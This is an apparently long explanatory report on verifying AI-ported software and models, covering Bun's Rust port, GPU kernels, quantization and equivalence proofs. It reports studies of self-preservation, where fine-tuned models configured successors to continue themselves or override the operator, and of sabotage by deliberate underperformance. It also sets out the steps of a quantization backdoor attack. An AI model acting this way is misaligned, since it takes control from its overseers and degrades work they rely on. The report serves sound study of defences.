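A test can also fail because the port improves on the original. One of Bun's tests gave a parser data nested 25,000 levels deep and expected an error. The Rust version needed less memory for each level, so it read the data successfully. The old limit was accidental: it was the depth at which the program ran out of space. But users sometimes depend on accidental limits, and an agent's runtime may have some that keep the agent from doing harm, such as a maximum command length. Before a port, engineers should decide which of these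 limits to keep and write them down as rules.

Rust's protection also has gaps, because programmers can mark a block of code as `unsafe`, which permits operations that the compiler can't check. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an independent breakdown of the project's history, describes a late phase in which agents worked through more than 14,000 places marked `unsafe`. Sumner counted about 13,000 in July, covering about 4% of the code. Most are single lines that deal with C or C++ libraries, and he expects the number to fall.

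### Were the protections checked separately?

Each of these ports involves code that could affect safety, though in different ways.

| Port | Possible failure | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Messages API | The new version drops part of a prompt or lets a blocked request through | Comparison of prompts, and test requests that the old version blocks |
| Copilot runtime | A tool runs without the approval it needs | A test in which the model asks for a forbidden action |
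| Bun | A file or network function behaves differently after Claude Code has approved its use | Tests of those functions with hostile inputs |

Anthropic's stated aim for the Messages API was parity, meaning that the new version should behave like the old one. This includes the protections, but comparing the two versions tests a protection only when a request triggers it. If one request in 100,000 triggers a filter, a million compared requests include about ten that do. A port could get all ten wrong and still match the old version on 99.999% of requests, so engineers need to score blocked requests separately.

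Downie's account of the Copilot port mentions end-to-end tests and human review but no separate check of the code that grants permissions. The existing tests may well include some forbidden actions, but an end-to-end test that gives an agent a normal programming task would still pass if every approval prompt had disappeared.

The Bun port poses less risk to the rules themselves, because Claude Code's permission prompts are in its own JavaScript, which the port did not change. But that JavaScript relies on Bun to open files, start programs and make encrypted connections. If Claude Code approved access to one file but Bun interpreted the path differently and opened another, the permission check would have worked correctly and still failed to protect the user.

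Sumner's team did look for security problems in the whole program. After the merge, they completed 11 rounds of review with Claude Code Security, an Anthropic product. They also began feeding random inputs to Bun's parsers continuously. By July the parsers had run 100 billion times, and this testing had led to about 15 corrections, which people reviewed. Sumner doesn't give dates for the security reviews, so some may have happened after 17 June, when Claude Code switched to the port. It would be safer to finish reviewing the file, process and network code before releasing an agent that depends on it.

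### How far to trust a company's own account

Published examples can't be used to work out how often ports fail, because companies choose which projects to write about and seldom write about the ones they abandon. Anthropic's guide mentions that individual developers there ported ten packages in a month, but it discusses only two in detail. One is a program that Mike Krieger moved from Python to 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. He compared the output of every command with the original and threw away two complete attempts before keeping the third.

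Anthropic and GitHub also sell the agents that did the work, so they have a reason to emphasise speed and cost. Sumner discloses his position at the start. Their reports are most convincing where they include details that an advertisement would leave out, such as weakened assertions, empty functions or a list of 19 regressions. Outsiders can check some of Sumner's claims because Bun's code and its history are public, but they can't do the same for the Messages API.

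The reports are good evidence that agents can now port very large programs and that the results can work for real users. Prisma, a software company, tested the new Bun on memory leaks and on a connection problem that had troubled it before, and said the port handled both perfectly. Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux after the switch, and Sumner adds that "otherwise, barely anyone noticed". That is reassuring about crashes and broken features, since users complain about those. It is much weaker evidence about a permission prompt that fails to appear in one session out of a million, because the user would see nothing unusual.

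Bug counts need similar care. Bun 1.4.0 fixes 128 bugs that were present in the last Zig version, against 19 known regressions. Users are probably better off, but the team had years to collect complaints about the old version and only weeks to collect them about the new one. The fixes also include work done after the translation, so the comparison partly reflects the team's later work.

A team may also lose access to the model that ported its code. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that Fable, the model Sumner had used, was unavailable for a time because of US export controls. A team in that situation can still use its tests and recorded outputs, but it cannot rely on the same model to repair any fault quickly.

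### Carrying a fixed core through every release

All three teams had to establish trust in hundreds of thousands of new lines of code, and they will have to repeat some of that work at the next port. One proposal is to put the most important protections in a small core and prove them once with a proof checker. Every release would then keep that core unchanged, and agents could rewrite everything around it.

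The rules that the core guarantees are called invariants because they must hold in every version. Let K be the core, Oₙ the rest of the software in release n, and I the set of traces that obey the invariants. The proof has to show that

Beh(K with O) ⊆ I for every possible O

This proof covers each Oₙ before anybody has written it. It requires that the rest of the software can act only through the core, K. If the rule is about deleting files, for example, the operating system has to refuse every deletion that doesn't come from K.

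Before each release, a gate outside the agent's control would carry out these checks:

1. The core is identical, bit for bit, to the copy that people approved.
2. The operating system's settings still prevent the other software from bypassing it.
3. The current version of the proof checker accepts the proof.
4. The remaining software passes its ordinary tests.

The first three checks are quick, and none of them becomes harder if the rest of the runtime grows from 80,000 lines to 800,000. A core that runs as a separate process can also stay in its original language. GitHub could have moved everything else from TypeScript to Rust without translating a permission check that already worked, although calls between processes are slower than calls within one.

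The software around a fixed core keeps changing, and the core's rules may not cover the changes. Suppose the core controls deletions and a later release adds a tool for cancelling cloud storage. Cancelling the storage destroys the files on it, but the core has no rule about cancellations. The core can refuse every action it doesn't recognise, which is safe but will annoy users, or people can extend the core and prove the new version. Either way, somebody has to notice that the new tool can destroy files the deletion rule was meant to protect.

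Approval is another weak point. "No deletion without a recorded approval" is easy to prove if the core only checks for a record. But if the surrounding software displays the question and reports the answer, a faulty port could report "yes" without asking anyone, and every trace would still satisfy the invariant. The core therefore has to display the question and read the answer itself. It also has to show the actual command, because a person who sees only the agent's description may be approving something else.

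## Moving the same model to new hardware or number formats

Claude's three-day port to AMD's chips in 2026 replaced the code that carries out the model's arithmetic. Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, described the project in a video for investors, which Willison (2026) transcribed. Such work used to occupy dozens of engineers, but the Mythos model did it "with basically no human intervention." It wrote or ported almost all of the kernels, which are routines that each perform one step of a model's calculations on a chip, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers.

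The three days covered only prompt processing for one model, and International Business Times' *Anthropic Says Its AI Model Cut AMD Chip Switch to Three Days* (2026) says they did not include training or the rest of Claude's operations. Some of the work will also need repeating for newer chips. Anthropic will use up to two gigawatts of the MI450 series under a deal that AMD (2026) announced in July. Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) explain in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* that the MI455X has a completely different instruction set from the MI355X, the chip in Claude's port, so it needs its own kernels and tests.

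Brown has said little in public about checking the result. At an AMD event in July, he said that one engineer had connected a rack of chips to Claude, told it to bring up the machine and left for the weekend. Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era* (2026) quotes him describing the resulting graph of the model's performance as "just going up and up and up". In the remarks that these outlets quote, he did not mention comparing the model's answers or refusals with those on other chips. Anthropic may well have made these comparisons before serving customers, since its *A postmortem of three recent issues*, about faults in 2025, mentions strict equivalence standards for the different chips it uses. But a graph of rising speed can't show that the answers are right, because a kernel also runs faster if it skips part of a calculation.

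### Faulty kernels that pass their tests

Engineers often accept an AI-written kernel if its output is close to a reference version's on a few random inputs of one size. Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, applied twelve stricter tests to 2,638 kernels that a public system had already accepted as correct. They showed that 39.5% of the kernels were broken however much rounding error one allows, and that 62.1% violated at least one requirement. A kernel can pass the usual test and still have serious faults:

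- It returns an ordinary number where the right result is infinity or an error marker.
- It gives different results from one run to the next.
- It fails when the size of the input changes.
- It keeps a running total in 16 bits where the reference uses 32.

A model with the third fault could behave normally in short conversations and badly in long ones. These kernels did not come from Anthropic, so the figures don't give an error rate for the AMD port, but they are a reason not to trust a port just because it passes the usual test. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) also warn in *KernelMutate* that developers commonly accept generated code for graphics processors (GPUs) after only a few differential tests.

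A team can combine several kinds of check. In *Towards Certificate-Driven Software Porting* (Jha, Ghosh and Ganesh, 2026), language models moved two functions of a particle-physics simulator from ordinary processors to GPUs. The system checked candidate versions using formal checks, numerical comparisons, physics-based tests and GPU safety tests. When a candidate failed, the system recorded the reason as a restriction and enforced it on later candidates, which raised the share passing the required checks from 55% to 90%. Engineers can test a ported language model in the same way, using known properties of its arithmetic in place of laws of physics. For example, the probabilities of all possible next words must add up to 1, and adding unrelated requests to a batch should change an answer's probabilities only by rounding.

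All this testing needs hardware. Shan and colleagues report that AMD's own engineers lack stable machines for automated tests, and that coding agents worsen the shortage because each one needs chips to test its code.

### Why identical weights can give different answers

Different chips add up long sums in different orders, and rounding makes the order matter. A common 16-bit format called bf16 can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. If a chip adds 256, 1 and 1 in this format and rounds after each step, the result depends on the order:

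(256 + 1) + 1 → 256 + 1 → 256

256 + (1 + 1) → 256 + 2 → 258

Both calculations follow the rounding rules. A large model adds up thousands of products for each number it computes, and even on one chip, the order of addition can depend on how many other requests the chip is handling.

The chips also round differently. Graziani (2026), in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores*, explains that the matrix multipliers in recent GPUs do not follow the usual standard for floating-point arithmetic. Details like how many bits they keep in a running total vary between manufacturers, and between generations from the same manufacturer. Software settings can't remove these differences, and the manufacturers don't document them. Graziani worked out the details for three generations of AMD chips and built software models that matched the hardware bit for bit on ten million sets of random inputs. Engineers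 could use such a model to calculate exactly what a chip should return, and so distinguish a kernel bug from ordinary rounding.

Compilers add further differences. To save time, a compiler may calculate in 32 bits where the program asks for 16, or combine two operations and round once instead of twice. Even extra precision can make two connected steps disagree if only one of them gets it.

Engineers may also store the weights in fewer bits, which is called quantization, to save memory and make the model cheaper to run. With four bits, the software has to round each weight to one of at most 16 levels, usually with a separate scale for each group of weights. This rounding changes the weights themselves, and usually alters the model's calculations far more than adding numbers in a different order does.

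Most numerical differences don't affect the answer. When two possible next words are almost tied, however, a tiny difference can reverse their order, and every later word depends on the ones before it. If a port changes the most likely word at one position in 1,000, independently each time, a 1,000-word answer made up of the most likely words has only about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of staying the same. Most of the changed answers would be just as good. But if the near-tie is between the first word of a refusal and the first word of a helpful answer to a dangerous request, rounding can determine whether the model refuses.

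### Three faults on Anthropic's servers in 2025

In August and September 2025, Claude's answers got worse although nobody had changed its weights. Anthropic was running the same models on Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, so the episode is a rough natural experiment. Anthropic traced the problem to three overlapping faults.

| Fault | Where it arose | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
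| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer prompts | Several services, not one type of chip | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August, and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August |
| A wrong setting sometimes made very unlikely words probable | TPUs | Opus 4 and 4.1 on 25–28 August, and Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September |
| A compiler bug sometimes removed the most likely word | TPUs | Haiku 3.5, and possibly some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

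Anthropic gives shares of requests only for the first fault. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. A fault in a small share of requests can reach many people because active users send many messages. The second fault produced Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious syntax errors in code.

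The compiler bug had the longest history. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU version occasionally dropped the most likely next word, and they added a workaround. They later traced the problem to a mismatch between steps using 16-bit and 32-bit numbers. In a simplified example, one step calculates the highest probability in 32 bits as 0.4012. Another step discards every word with a probability below that, but it reads the most likely word's probability in 16 bits, as 0.4004, and so discards that word too.

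In late August 2025 the engineers fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which seemed unnecessary by then. But the workaround had been masking a bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely words. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, that method sometimes returned completely wrong results. The same code worked correctly on ordinary processors. On TPUs, the bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after the method and on whether debugging tools were on. A comparison with an ordinary processor could have exposed the bug, but only at a batch size that triggered it. Anthropic has since switched to an exact method.

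Anthropic's usual checks, which include benchmarks, safety evaluations and trial releases to small groups, did not catch these faults. One reason is that Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so a damaged answer can still end up correct. Another is that benchmark scores are noisy. If 0.8% of a 1,000-question benchmark had gone to the wrong servers, and half of those answers had become wrong as a result, the score would have dropped by 0.4 percentage points. That is less than the standard error from the choice of questions alone, which is about 1.3 points for a model that gets 80% right. Privacy rules also limited the engineers' access to the conversations users complained about.

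Anthropic responded with evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and plans to run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. It doesn't report whether the faults affected refusals. A fault that makes unlikely words probable could in principle turn a refusal into an answer, and a user who got that answer would have little reason to complain.

### Bounding the difference between two networks

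A proof can cover every input in a chosen range, including rare ones. In equivalence checking for neural networks, the simplest goal is to show that the outputs of the old network, f, and the new one, f′, stay within a tolerance ε for every input x in a range X:

|f′(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x in X

The obvious method, working out each network's output range separately and comparing the two, can greatly overstate how much the networks differ. Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, give the example of f(x) = 2.1x and f′(x) = 2x, with x between −1 and 1. The outputs range from −2.1 to 2.1 and from −2 to 2, so the ranges alone would allow a difference of up to 4.1. But the outputs never differ by more than 0.1, because both networks receive the same x. Two leading tools, which lose track of this connection, failed to prove that a network was equivalent to itself.

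ReluDiff goes through both networks together and bounds the difference after each layer. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by w in the old network and by w′ in the new one, and call the inputs h and h′. Then

w′h′ − wh = w′(h′ − h) + (w′ − w)h

The first term on the right carries forward the difference from the previous layer, and the second adds the effect of the changed weight. Many networks then apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and can't make the difference larger.

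To continue the example, add a ReLU and a second layer whose weight changes from 3.2 to 3. The old network's value h is between 0 and 2.1 when it enters the second layer, and the difference so far is between −0.1 and 0.1. The final difference therefore lies between

3 × (−0.1) − 0.2 × 2.1 = −0.72 and 3 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0 = 0.3

Separate ranges would have given −6.72 to 6. The true range is −0.72 to 0, so ReluDiff's bound is slightly too wide but safe. When a bound is too wide to prove the property, ReluDiff divides the inputs into smaller ranges and tries again. In tests on networks for aircraft collision avoidance, handwritten digits and human activity recognition, it proved 745 of 842 properties, while no other tool proved more than 413.

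*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) improved the method in a tool called VeryDiff. The tool describes the possible values in each layer with a zonotope, which writes every value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. Sharing the unknowns captures how values rise and fall together. VeryDiff follows one zonotope for each network and a third for the difference between them, which starts at zero. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) illustrates that the third zonotope stays at zero through every layer when the two networks are identical. The proof then takes a single pass. On networks for classifying particle jets at CERN, VeryDiff's median speed was more than 300 times that of a leading general-purpose tool.

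*Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) extends VeryDiff to another kind of port, in which engineers replace a network's activation functions with polynomials so that it can run on encrypted data.

### When a small difference changes the decision

Small changes in a model's outputs can change its decisions. Suppose a system refuses any request with a danger score of at least 0.99. The original network computes this score as 0.98x, where x is between 0 and 1. In the copy, rounding turns the weight 0.98 into 1, so the score becomes x. The two scores never differ by more than 0.02, but the original never refuses a request, because its highest possible score is 0.98, while the copy refuses every request with x of 0.99 or more.

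In this case the port added refusals. If the original had been x and the copy 0.98x, the port would have removed every refusal and still met the same tolerance.

If a separate filter uses a numerical threshold and the copy's scores differ from the original's by at most ε, engineers can lower the copy's threshold by ε to guarantee that it refuses everything the original refused. In the dangerous version of the example, the new threshold is 0.97. The copy then refuses whenever 0.98x ≥ 0.97, which means x is at least about 0.9898, so it refuses every request the original refused and a few more.

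A stricter definition, top-answer equivalence, requires both networks to rank the same answer highest for every input. If the possible answers are "refuse" and "comply", this definition rules out both versions of the failure. Teuber and colleagues proved that checking top-answer equivalence is coNP-complete for ReLU networks, as other researchers had already shown for tolerances. In the worst case, the running time of every known method grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

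They also found that tracking the difference between the networks, which helps greatly with tolerances, doesn't help show that both make the same decision. If "refuse" leads "comply" by 0.001, a tiny difference can reverse the decision, but if it leads by 0.8, a much larger difference is harmless. The tool therefore needs accurate bounds on the scores themselves. To make the problem easier, they require agreement only where a network is confident in its answer, and VeryDiff certified 327% more test cases of this kind than the general-purpose tool. This works poorly for refusals because the guarantee excludes borderline requests, which attackers look for.

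Top-answer equivalence is also too weak for a language model that picks its words at random. If the word that begins a refusal has a probability of 99% in the old version and 51% in the new one, it is the top word in both, but the new version refuses much less often. A tolerance on the scores that the model converts into probabilities gives better protection. If each score changes by at most ε, the probability of any n-word reply changes by a factor of at most

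e^(2εn)

With ε = 0.01 and n = 100, the factor is 7.4, so a harmful reply with a one-in-a-million chance could become about seven times as likely. This assumes the software samples directly from the model's probabilities. If it first excludes the least likely words, a very small change in the probabilities can make a word just below the cut-off go from impossible to possible. Anthropic notes that its corrected method may include slightly different words near the cut-off.

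### How large a network can researchers check?

Full proofs still cover only small networks, far smaller than models like Claude. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) works with language models of one to three layers that classify text as positive or negative. It verifies one network at a time, which is easier than comparing two.

One difficulty is that worst-case errors can multiply. *BlockCert* (2025) bounds the error for each block, or layer, of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, and combines the results. If block i adds an error of at most εᵢ, and each later block can enlarge an existing error by at most a factor L, then the total for N blocks is at most

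ε₁Lᴺ⁻¹ + ε₂Lᴺ⁻² + … + ε_N

If 22 blocks each have an error of 0.001, the total error is at most 0.022 when L is 1. When L is 2, the limit is over 4,000, which is useless even if the real error is tiny. *BlockCert* measures block errors on sample prompts and assumes a limit on their growth, so it does not claim a guarantee that covers all inputs.

Other certificates cover only part of a model. *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (2026) describes one for OLMoE-1B-7B that allows any combination of sign changes among 27,550 weights in the final layer. It checks whether the model's top choice for the next word leads by enough that all the permitted changes together can't displace it. The guarantee holds only if the weights of the expert and routing layers stay fixed. It limits how much prediction error can rise, but not how many requests the model stops refusing.

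Even a machine-checked proof about quantization may not apply to the model that people use. *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026) acknowledges that its checked proofs don't show that the rounding software follows the mathematical description.

### Comparing samples of answers

For a full-sized model, engineers have to rely on samples. In a two-sample test, they send the same prompts to both versions and measure how different the two sets of replies are. One measure is

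(average similarity within the old set) + (average similarity within the new set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets)

The result is close to zero if the replies come from the same distribution. To find out how large it could be by chance, the engineers shuffle each prompt's replies between the two sets many times and recalculate the result each time. If the original result exceeds 95% of the shuffled results, they conclude that the versions differ.

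Gao, Liang and Guestrin used a test of this kind in *Model Equality Testing* (2024) to check whether companies that host open models serve the published versions. With an average of ten replies per prompt, the test detected changes such as quantization with a median success rate of 77%. Of 31 commercial services for Meta's Llama models, 11 gave replies whose distribution detectably differed from that of the published version. A company can test its own port more precisely by feeding the same text to both versions and comparing their probabilities for every next word, which avoids the noise of random replies.

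Detecting a small change in refusals takes many more prompts. Engineers need about 2,300 requests per version to have an 80% chance of noticing that the refusal rate for harmful requests has fallen from 99% to 98%, and about 23,500 for a fall from 99.9% to 99.8%. As with the 3/n limit, the result applies only to requests like the ones in the sample.

A two-sample test is also the wrong test for a port. It checks for any difference between the versions, and rounding makes nearly every port differ slightly, so almost any port would fail with enough data and pass with very little. An equivalence test instead requires evidence that the difference is small. The engineers choose a margin in advance, such as one percentage point, and accept the port only if the data rule out a larger difference.

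Developers who claim that compression barely affected a model rarely set a standard for checking that claim. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examines 17 such published claims and finds none that a reader could check against a standard set by its author. It also compares two 4-bit versions of one model, made with the quantization methods GPTQ and AWQ, on the same 1,000 mathematics problems. Their scores differed by only 0.58 percentage points, but they disagreed on 17.66% of the problems. Only one version was right on about 9.1% of problems and only the other on about 8.5%, so the disagreements almost cancelled out in the scores. By a standard calculation, engineers would need about 3,800 problems for an 80% chance of showing that two such versions are within two percentage points of each other, even if they are equally good.

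Disagreements about refusals can cancel out in the same way. Suppose that, out of 1,000 requests, a port answers 50 dangerous ones that the original refused and refuses 50 harmless ones that the original answered. The overall refusal rate is unchanged. Engineers therefore need to compare the versions request by request and separately count the requests that only the original refused. They should also run the original twice to see how many answers differ by chance.

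### Fewer bits and weaker refusals

Quantization is probably the number format change most likely to affect refusals. Chen and colleagues, in *Q-resafe* (2025), evaluated several common quantization methods and found that quantization can weaken a model's safety training. They restored much of the lost safety by adjusting selected weights afterwards. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) argues for measuring both how far quantization moves the weights and how consistently the model makes the same decisions. The second measure matters more for safety, since a small change to the wrong weights could remove a refusal.

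One possible reason for the damage is that safety training may change many weights only slightly. Suppose it raises a weight from 0.32 to 0.38, and the new format allows only multiples of 0.2. Both values round to 0.4, so rounding erases the training's effect on that weight. The calibration data may also matter. GPTQ and AWQ use sample text to determine which errors to avoid, so if the sample contains no dangerous requests, little in either method protects the model's responses to them.

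An attacker can exploit the rounding deliberately, as Egashira and colleagues showed in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024). Like tampering during compilation, the attack hides the harmful behaviour until a later stage of preparing the model:

1. The attacker trains the model to misbehave.
2. For each weight, the attacker works out which values would round to the same quantized value.
3. The attacker trains the model to behave well again, but keeps every weight within that range.

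In the example above, the attacker could move a weight from 0.38 to 0.32 in the third step without changing its quantized value. The full-precision model then behaves normally, and the harmful behaviour returns when somebody quantizes it. Egashira and colleagues used this method to make models that wrote insecure code only after quantization.

Safety tests on the original weights can't detect problems that appear only after quantization, however many prompts they include. Engineers have to test the quantized file on the type of chip and at the batch sizes that will serve users, and repeat the tests when any of these changes. If the model being ported helped choose the rounding method or the calibration text, someone other than the model should choose the test prompts.

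## Experiments on AI systems that train or design their successors

Engineers who move a model to new chips can check that the new version gives the same answers as the old one, but that test would count every improvement in a successor as a fault. Comparing weights doesn't work either, because even two networks that compute exactly the same function can have different weights. The order of the units within a layer is arbitrary, and a layer of 1,000 units has more than 10²⁵⁶⁷ possible orders.

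### Comparing behaviour with a written specification

Engineers can still compare how often each model breaks a written rule. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, note that the December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec bars its assistant from pursuing self-preservation, escape from shutdown or the accumulation of resources as ends in themselves. Testers can turn such a rule into scenarios, run both models through them, and accept the successor only if the results rule out a meaningful rise in violations. The test is one-sided because a drop in violations is acceptable.

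A more capable successor can be more dangerous even if it refuses harmful requests just as often. Suppose 1,000 people ask the old model how to make a dangerous chemical. It refuses 900 and gives the other 100 instructions that don't work. A successor that refuses at the same rate but is better at chemistry could give 100 people instructions that work. Testers therefore have to count refusals and harmful results separately.

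Models already help build their successors. Hao and Ho mention that models write training data, evaluate partly trained versions and steer training runs. A model that evaluates its successor could easily miss a fault or deliberately ignore it.

### What models choose when they configure a successor

Hao and Ho tested whether a model's idea of what "I" refers to affects its decisions. They fine-tuned five versions of each of five open-weight models: Gemma-4-31B-it, gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Muse-Glimmer-30B and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. One version of each model learned that "I" refers to its weights, and the other four learned that it refers to their running process, model family, goal or preferences. Each version trained on 1,200 short dialogues about identity. Hao and Ho had another model check that no dialogue expressed a wish, an intention or a value judgment.

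In the main successor scenario, the model is developing its own replacement at the operator's request. The new model is more capable but doesn't yet have goals, preferences or a clear idea of itself. The old model will be retired, though a backup will be kept, and the old model must choose one of three ways to train the new one. Each version answered 192 times, with the options in varying order.

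| What the model learned that it is | Successor sees itself as the model's continuation | Successor puts the model's instructions above the operator's | Successor takes instructions from the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original models) | 4% | 0% | 96% |
| Its weights | 11% | 4% | 85% |
| Its running process | 10% | 4% | 86% |
| Its model family | 48% | 8% | 43% |
| Its goal | 44% | 10% | 46% |
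| Its preferences | 43% | 17% | 41% |

The models in the last three rows made the successor their continuation about half the time. The difference between the groups makes sense because a newly trained model can't have the old weights or be the old process, but it can belong to the same family or take over a goal.

Hao and Ho describe this as acting against the operator's instruction, but their scenario doesn't support so strong a claim. The operator asks for a successor without saying how to configure it, and a successor that sees itself as a continuation of an obedient model might also be obedient. Only the middle option clearly takes authority away from the operator, and the same three groups chose it 8% to 17% of the time. This is still disturbing because the original models never chose it and nothing in the training dialogues recommended it.

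In a second scenario, the models could change the mix of examples that would teach the successor what it is. The fine-tuned versions gave half of the mix to their own idea of the self in 67% to 88% of answers. In a third scenario, the models chose between passing on an attribute, such as a goal, and passing on only the belief that a model is its goal. The family, goal and preference versions kept their own attribute at least 94% of the time.

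Hao and Ho conclude that the models want to continue themselves, but much of this last result could also be explained by a general tendency to leave approved settings alone. The original models kept their preferences 98% of the time without any training about identity. When Hao and Ho asked three of the models to configure the successor of an unrelated system, the fine-tuned versions mostly made the same choices as they had for their own successors. The gpt-oss version that identified with its goal kept the existing goal in 94% of answers about its own successor and 96% of answers about the other system's. The Muse version that identified with its family, however, favoured its own, by 89% to 61%.

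### From staged choices to conduct

These results are all answers to multiple-choice questions. The models had no tools and no real successor to train, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once. The answers can overstate the danger, because the scenario doesn't let the model ask the operator what to do, and because real tampering would take many steps that somebody might notice. They can also understate it if a model recognises a test and gives the approved answer. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to what the models would actually do. The comparison between versions is more informative, because every version faced the same question. Training on 1,200 short dialogues about identity, which didn't mention successors' loyalties, raised the share choosing "continuation" from 4% to almost 50% in three of the five versions. Developers who change how a model describes itself would do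 well to repeat their successor tests afterwards.

The UK's AI Security Institute uses tasks that are closer to real work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes scenarios in which a model serves as a research assistant inside an AI company. It may have to write training data for another model, summarise experiments on several versions of a model, or choose monitors to watch live traffic. In each task, it can sabotage the work by doing less than its best. In some scenarios the research threatens to replace the assistant, and the testers measure the effect of this threat by comparing them with matching versions that remove it.

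Testers need the matching version because deliberate underperformance looks much like an ordinary mistake. Suppose a model leaves a key result out of 6% of summaries when the result would help to replace it, and out of 2% otherwise. The 2% is its normal error rate, and the extra 4 percentage points are evidence of sabotage. Testers would need about 375 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size, which could be expensive for long research tasks.

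### Traits that pass through unrelated data

An older model can also influence its successor without making any choice about it. Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025 that a model can pass on a trait through data that has nothing to do with the trait, and named the effect subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment:

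1. The researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers.
4. A "student" model trains on the remaining answers.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that the trait can also be harmful. A person reviewing the training data would see only numbers.

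Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical explanation for students that start from the same weights as the teacher. A simplified version goes as follows. Let the student have weights w and the teacher w + d, where d is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. For any input, let g record how strongly the output responds to each weight. The two outputs then differ by about g·d. One small training step towards the teacher's output changes the student's weights by

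η (g·d) g

where η is the step size. To see how far this moves the student in the direction of d, multiply it by d:

η (g·d) (g·d) = η (g·d)² ≥ 0

A square is never negative, so the step moves the student towards the teacher's change or at right angles to it, but not away from it. The argument doesn't depend on the content of the input, which is why training on number lists can pass a love of cats from teacher to student. However, the argument covers only a single step from a shared starting point, and it doesn't guarantee the same direction throughout a long training run.

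Researchers disagree about when the effect occurs in practice. Nief and colleagues found it with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. The effect was strongest when the addition was of medium size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended heavily on the standing instructions. In one experiment with a Qwen model, wolves appeared in 8.9% of answers before training. After training, they appeared in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same standing instructions as the training, but in only 12.9% when the test had none.

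Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer when they trained all the weights. Their models were much smaller, mostly with 160 million weights, so both results may be right for the models tested. They also varied what the teacher and student had in common. As a control, they trained other students on numbers from a teacher without the trait.

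| Relation between teacher and student | Share of students that beat every control | Median rise in preference among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

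Using a teacher from another model family therefore reduces the risk but does not remove it. Even with different starting weights and a different data order, one student's preference rose by 61 points. Tang and colleagues also cite two studies in which preferences passed between families through filtered ordinary text, which can carry more meaning than numbers.

Part of the signal lies in how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues replaced each number in the training data with a random one, preserving only the teacher's overall frequencies. In the small Pythia models, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained, compared with 5% to 36% in the larger OLMo models. Developers could detect some of this signal by comparing word and number frequencies with those of a trusted model, but they would miss other patterns.

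The effect also appeared when the student wrote the text itself and learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to each possible next word, which is close to using an old model as a grader. A few hundred distinct texts, used repeatedly, produced about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 did. Limiting the old model to grading, or to a small amount of data, therefore doesn't prevent it from passing on a trait.

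### What the inside of a model can reveal

Several researchers have looked for the inherited trait inside the student. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains the transfer in terms of steering vectors, which are lists of numbers that push a model's answers in a particular direction, such as towards cats, when added to its internal state. Training gives the student its own vector, which imitates the effect of the teacher's.

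*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies the trait directly from the change in the student's weights. It finds the internal directions that correspond to particular words in the original model, then checks which of them the weight change aligns with. This doesn't require the training data, so it could help a team that has inherited a model with poor records.

The main benefit of inspecting the weights is that it can reveal traits that behavioural tests miss. Testers who gave Nief's Qwen student no standing instructions would have seen little sign of the wolf trait, even though the weights had changed. For cats and eagles, Nief and colleagues found that switching off the trained addition only at the word "Qwen" in the standing instructions removed most of the effect. Testers can use a suspicious direction in the weights to choose which prompts to try next.

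These methods work best when the new model is a fine-tuned copy of the old one, because researchers can subtract one set of weights from the other. They can't do this usefully with a successor trained from scratch, so they would have to identify the direction for a trait separately in each model, for example by recording the internal states that the same prompts produce, and then judge whether the two directions play the same role. Researchers can also search only for directions they think of, so finding no warning signs is weaker evidence than detecting a trait, especially if someone has deliberately hidden a backdoor.

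### An agent that removed its checker's markers

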